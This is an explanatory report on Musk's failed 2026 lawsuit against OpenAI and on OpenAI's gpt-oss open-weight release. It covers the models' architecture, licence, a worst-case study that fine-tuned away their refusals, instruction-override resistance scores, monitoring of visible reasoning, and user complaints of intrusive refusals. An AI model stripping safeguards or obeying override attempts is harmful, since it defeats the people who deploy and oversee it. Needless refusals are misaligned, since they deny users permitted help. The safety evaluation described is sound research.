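The trial began in late April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, the judge divided it into a liability phase and, if necessary, a remedies phase, and gave the jury only an advisory role, so the decision would be hers.

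Musk's counsel argued that Altman and Brockman had stripped the non-profit of meaningful resources through deals with Microsoft worth $13 billion, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026). If the jurors believed that, neither the open-source condition nor the non-profit condition would hold, and no one would need to interpret "when applicable".

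In closing arguments, both sides framed the case as a question of whom to trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said OpenAI could not win if the jurors disbelieved Altman. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) quoted a lawyer for the other side as calling Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That is slightly overstated on open-sourcing, because the certificate supports part of what Musk said.

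By then, Musk was also mainly seeking money and control. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* lists his demands as hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. The list does not include an order to open-source anything.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The finding covered the charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the charitable-trust claim, Local News Matters explained.

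The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on their form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). MLex summarised the result as a verdict that OpenAI "did not breach" Musk's charitable trust, which overstates what they decided. Neither the jurors nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had promised to open-source its technology, whether Musk's donations depended on that, or whether OpenAI had broken any such promise.

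Musk also read too much into the verdict, but in his own favor. The jury's finding that his complaint came too late did not mean that it was true, yet he wrote on X that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it".

### How the time limit worked

Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment, FindLaw reported. Each period began when he discovered the alleged wrong, or should have, which could be after it happened. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the charitable-trust claim was late if he knew or should have known of the breach before 5 August 2021. He said he had realised only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, but the jury found that he knew earlier.

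The jurors considered those two claims and did not review OpenAI's closed models one by one. As an illustration, here is where the main closures fall.

| What OpenAI closed | Date | Relative to 5 August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, larger versions withheld | February to November 2019 | before |
| One model it agreed with Microsoft not to open-source for a year | 2019 | before |
| GPT-3, available only through an API | June 2020 | before |
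| GPT-3, licensed exclusively to Microsoft | September 2020 | before |
| ChatGPT, weights withheld | November 2022 | after |
| GPT-4, weights and technical details withheld | March 2023 | after |

The two-year limit moves the cutoff to 5 August 2022, but every row stays on the same side of it. Counting back three years from the abandoned state suit, which puts the cutoff at the end of February 2021, would not help either.

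If OpenAI broke its promise by closing GPT-3, Musk sued too late, because his own public comments show that he knew about it in September 2020. After reading about Microsoft's exclusive licence that month, he said that it seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. It is less clear whether the 2019 agreement also made his suit late, because its terms could start the limitations period only once Musk had reason to know about them.

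If the breach was the secrecy around GPT-4, as Musk had alleged in the state suit, he sued within seventeen months of it, well within both time limits. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4 only continued a policy he had denounced in 2020. Musk could reply that OpenAI had at least published a detailed paper on GPT-3, so hiding the design of GPT-4 was a new wrong. That argument seems reasonable on openness alone, but it would have helped him much less in the non-profit dispute, because OpenAI had publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

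### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and called the result a "calendar technicality". Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk knew about the alleged breach is largely factual.

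Swift (2026) reported on 26 May, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that Musk's lawyers were preparing for an appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on antitrust claims. No later step is confirmed, including the filing of the appeal. The unfinished second phase could delay the appeal, because parties in federal court normally appeal only after a final judgment on the whole case. xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, but in a separate suit about trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Even if Musk won an appeal on timing, he would still have to prove that OpenAI had made the promise and broken it.

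## The gpt-oss release and what followed (2025–2026)

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

### Altman's change of position

Altman had signalled the change on 31 January, when a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research". His reply is famous for the admission that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history. In the full answer, quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, he gave this as his personal view and added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority". Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, suggested a smaller step, opening older models that were no longer state of the art, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot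 (2025).

The exchange came days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). R1 was strong and reportedly cheap to build. Altman conceded on Reddit that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years".

On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model. He explained only that the company had thought about it for a long time, that other priorities had come first, and that "now it feels important to do", according to TMTPost's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI’s First Open-Weight AI Model in Years* (2025). He promised extra safety work because people would modify the model after release, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) reported.

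OpenAI then missed two release dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that Altman put off the release in June because the researchers had made unexpected progress. In July he delayed it again for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", in a post that Gizmodo (2025) quoted. OpenAI had made the same point about GPT-2 in 2019.

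### Stated reasons and suspected ones

In its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI said open models would help researchers, small organisations and emerging markets that could not afford or adapt proprietary ones. It also said models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails". Altman also mentioned privacy and said people should be able to control and modify their own AI.

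He was blunter about competition at a press briefing that August. He said that without a release, the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open models. NDTV quoted him as saying this was not the only factor, "but that loomed large". Rivalry with China is therefore one of OpenAI's own stated reasons for the release.

The commercial motives for the release are inferred, though plausible. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, pointed to customers who could not use OpenAI's API, such as a bank that won't let data leave its own systems or a factory whose machines are offline. An open model would let OpenAI reach them. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, thought it would also let OpenAI serve a client on everything from the cloud to a laptop without relying on another company's model. Both spoke to Goldman (2025) for *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*. Rao predicted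 a model that was big but not too big, because OpenAI could not risk competing with its own paid products. The release fits his prediction, and OpenAI launched the closed GPT-5 two days later.

Rao also accused OpenAI of "talking out of both sides". It had previously cited the risk that Chinese firms would use its technology as a reason not to release open models, but now presented an open model as a way to compete with those firms. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI releases only what its rivals already know how to build. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) cited Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who described roughly this approach. Patel said OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known architectural components, so the models revealed none of the techniques behind its best systems.

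### The two models

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes in detail. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the experts and sends the token through the four that score highest. All the experts must stay in memory, even though each token uses only a few.

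| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128, of which 4 run | 32, of which 4 run |
| Memory needed | one 80 GB graphics chip | 16 GB |

The memory figures also depend on compression, because OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. At the more common 16 bits, the larger model would take up about 234 GB and not fit on one chip.

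The larger model has more than five times as many parameters as the smaller one but needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an independent evaluation, measured a similar ratio in speed, with the smaller model running at 178 tokens per second and the larger at 128.

OpenAI compared the models with o4-mini and o3-mini, two of its smaller closed reasoning models. In the announcement, it said that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini in competitive programming, general problem solving and tool use, and beats it on health questions and competition mathematics. In the model card, it said only that gpt-oss-120b approaches o4-mini's accuracy. According to OpenAI, the smaller model matches or beats o3-mini on the same tests. With tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% and the smaller model 98.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

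The card also contains less flattering results, which the announcement leaves out.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in 14 languages, correct | 81.3% | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| Short factual questions, answered wrongly | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| Questions about people, answered wrongly | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| Attempts to override the system's instructions, resisted | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

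The models had no web access for the factual questions, and OpenAI attributed the errors to the models' small size, since small models store fewer facts. The last row matters to businesses because it is harder to stop users from getting a chatbot built on gpt-oss to ignore the company's instructions.

At the launch, OpenAI declined to compare the models' general abilities with those of DeepSeek's models or Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said it would leave that to others. It did make such comparisons in its safety study, where the strength of a Chinese model supported the case for release.

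### The licence and the missing pieces

OpenAI released both models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, modify, sell and redistribute them, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices and mark the files they change. These terms are less restrictive than Meta's for its Llama models, which exclude services with more than 700 million monthly users. Altman had promised that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like imposing such a limit.

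OpenAI also published more technical detail than it had for GPT-4. The model card gives the architecture and the computing used to train the larger model, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At cloud prices that is roughly $4 million to $8 million, by the estimate of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI releases, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. (Goldman's launch report said OpenAI had kept the routing mechanism secret, but the card describes it.)

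OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the training recipe. The model card describes the data in a few lines, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release, under free terms, the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. gpt-oss meets the first requirement but fails the second, because OpenAI published code for running the models but not for training them. It also clearly fails the third. So the models are open-weight but not open-source, although "oss" usually stands for open-source software and Hugging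 Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) used "open-source" more loosely.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model with its weights, data and training code, so full openness is possible for a developer with less to lose commercially.

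### The worst-case study

Developers of open models had usually tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals. OpenAI therefore examined how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025).

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars for computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they first fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

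The study assessed the altered model against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks. Under the framework, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study also compared the altered model with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

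In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the others. It did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable open model, usually by a small margin. But on a new test of troubleshooting real laboratory work, both the altered and the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models.

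The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model scored slightly below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' biological capabilities without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI cited the findings in its decision to publish.

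The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 was itself close to the High threshold in biology. It had outscored experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High, though he thought the release made the world safer on balance.

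The comparison with other open models depended on timing. DeepSeek was the main rival when OpenAI began the work, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out in July 2025, before it was finished. According to the model card, those two models closed the gap with gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June as planned, it would have had a weaker case that the model added little beyond existing open models.

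Mowshowitz warned that each developer can point to existing models to justify releasing something slightly more dangerous, which then becomes the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning and said developers must also consider absolute risk. Test scores also don't reflect that Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip.

The study was also biased in the other direction. The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so they probably understated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated the difference gpt-oss made.

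### What the reviewers could not see

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI added training on faulty laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attacker stronger.

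METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine of them. METR was satisfied on five of the six it considered most urgent. The sixth was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that the rating was a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them.

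This is an improvement on GPT-2, for which OpenAI named no threshold. A threshold fixed in advance constrains the company if it exists and OpenAI follows it, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI on both points.

The review was limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It said it had kept its conclusions but removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one.

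### A test instead of stages

OpenAI released both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day and relied on pre-release testing, whereas it had released GPT-2 in stages.

The new method suits an irreversible decision better in one respect, because it examined the most capable model in the release, in its most dangerous form, while OpenAI could still decide not to publish. Watching people use a small GPT-2 could only hint at how they would use a large one, and it was slow to detect skilled attackers, whom the 2025 study simulated directly.

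But staged release produced evidence from the real world, while the 2025 study relied on proxies. Most of its biology tests were harmless exercises standing in for steps in dangerous work, and answering questions about a laboratory procedure differs from carrying it out. The study could also miss harms outside its two domains.

OpenAI could have combined the methods by publishing gpt-oss-20b first. Instead it opened a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems after the release. The findings could improve later models, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

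### How the models fared with users

Early users broadly confirmed the strengths OpenAI had claimed in mathematics and science. The reports Mowshowitz collected were mixed in other areas. People complained of poor general knowledge and intrusive refusals, and one user could not get the model to acknowledge that he was typing the lyrics to "Gangsta's Paradise". Several found it weak at using tools, an ability OpenAI had advertised. Companies hosting the models may have caused some of these problems, because gpt-oss needs a particular message format and performs much worse without it.

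Mowshowitz thought the release was a huge mistake for another reason. gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, and competitors can train their own models on that text, a technique called distillation. He expected Chinese developers to do this and narrow the gap with American ones. OpenAI left the reasoning visible, and did not train it to look good, so that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Distillation and better monitoring are both plausible effects. The gap stayed narrow, but Chinese developers already had strong reasoning models before August 2025, so it is hard to attribute that to gpt-oss.

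### From gpt-oss to December 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content moderation models fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models. A platform writes its own rules, and the model judges whether a piece of text breaks them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* applied the earlier worst-case study to the new models without repeating it, because the fine-tuning had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable, since an attacker could already start from the original gpt-oss.

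The same month, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership. One term allows OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet capability criteria, which the companies did not specify.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6 between 9 July and 4 November 2026, but its list of releases for that period includes no general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. In late August it was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its Jalapeño chip, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had nothing newer to use, because an older model can be a convenient benchmark.

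OpenAI's closed models have since moved far ahead of gpt-oss, which could not complete a single simulated attack in August 2025. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

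OpenAI could not publish Astra's weights and keep its safeguards in force, because fine-tuning easily removes refusals, as its own study showed. The same problem may soon affect smaller models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. This could explain why gpt-oss has no successor, though OpenAI may also have commercial reasons or other priorities.

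Other developers' open models kept pace much better. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best of them three points behind the leading closed model on a general capability index and estimated the lag at about four months. The best model that runs on a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. gpt-oss-120b also runs on a single chip, so it is probably at least that far behind.

Altman had wanted to keep the world from building mostly on Chinese open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but the outcome Altman feared had largely happened there.
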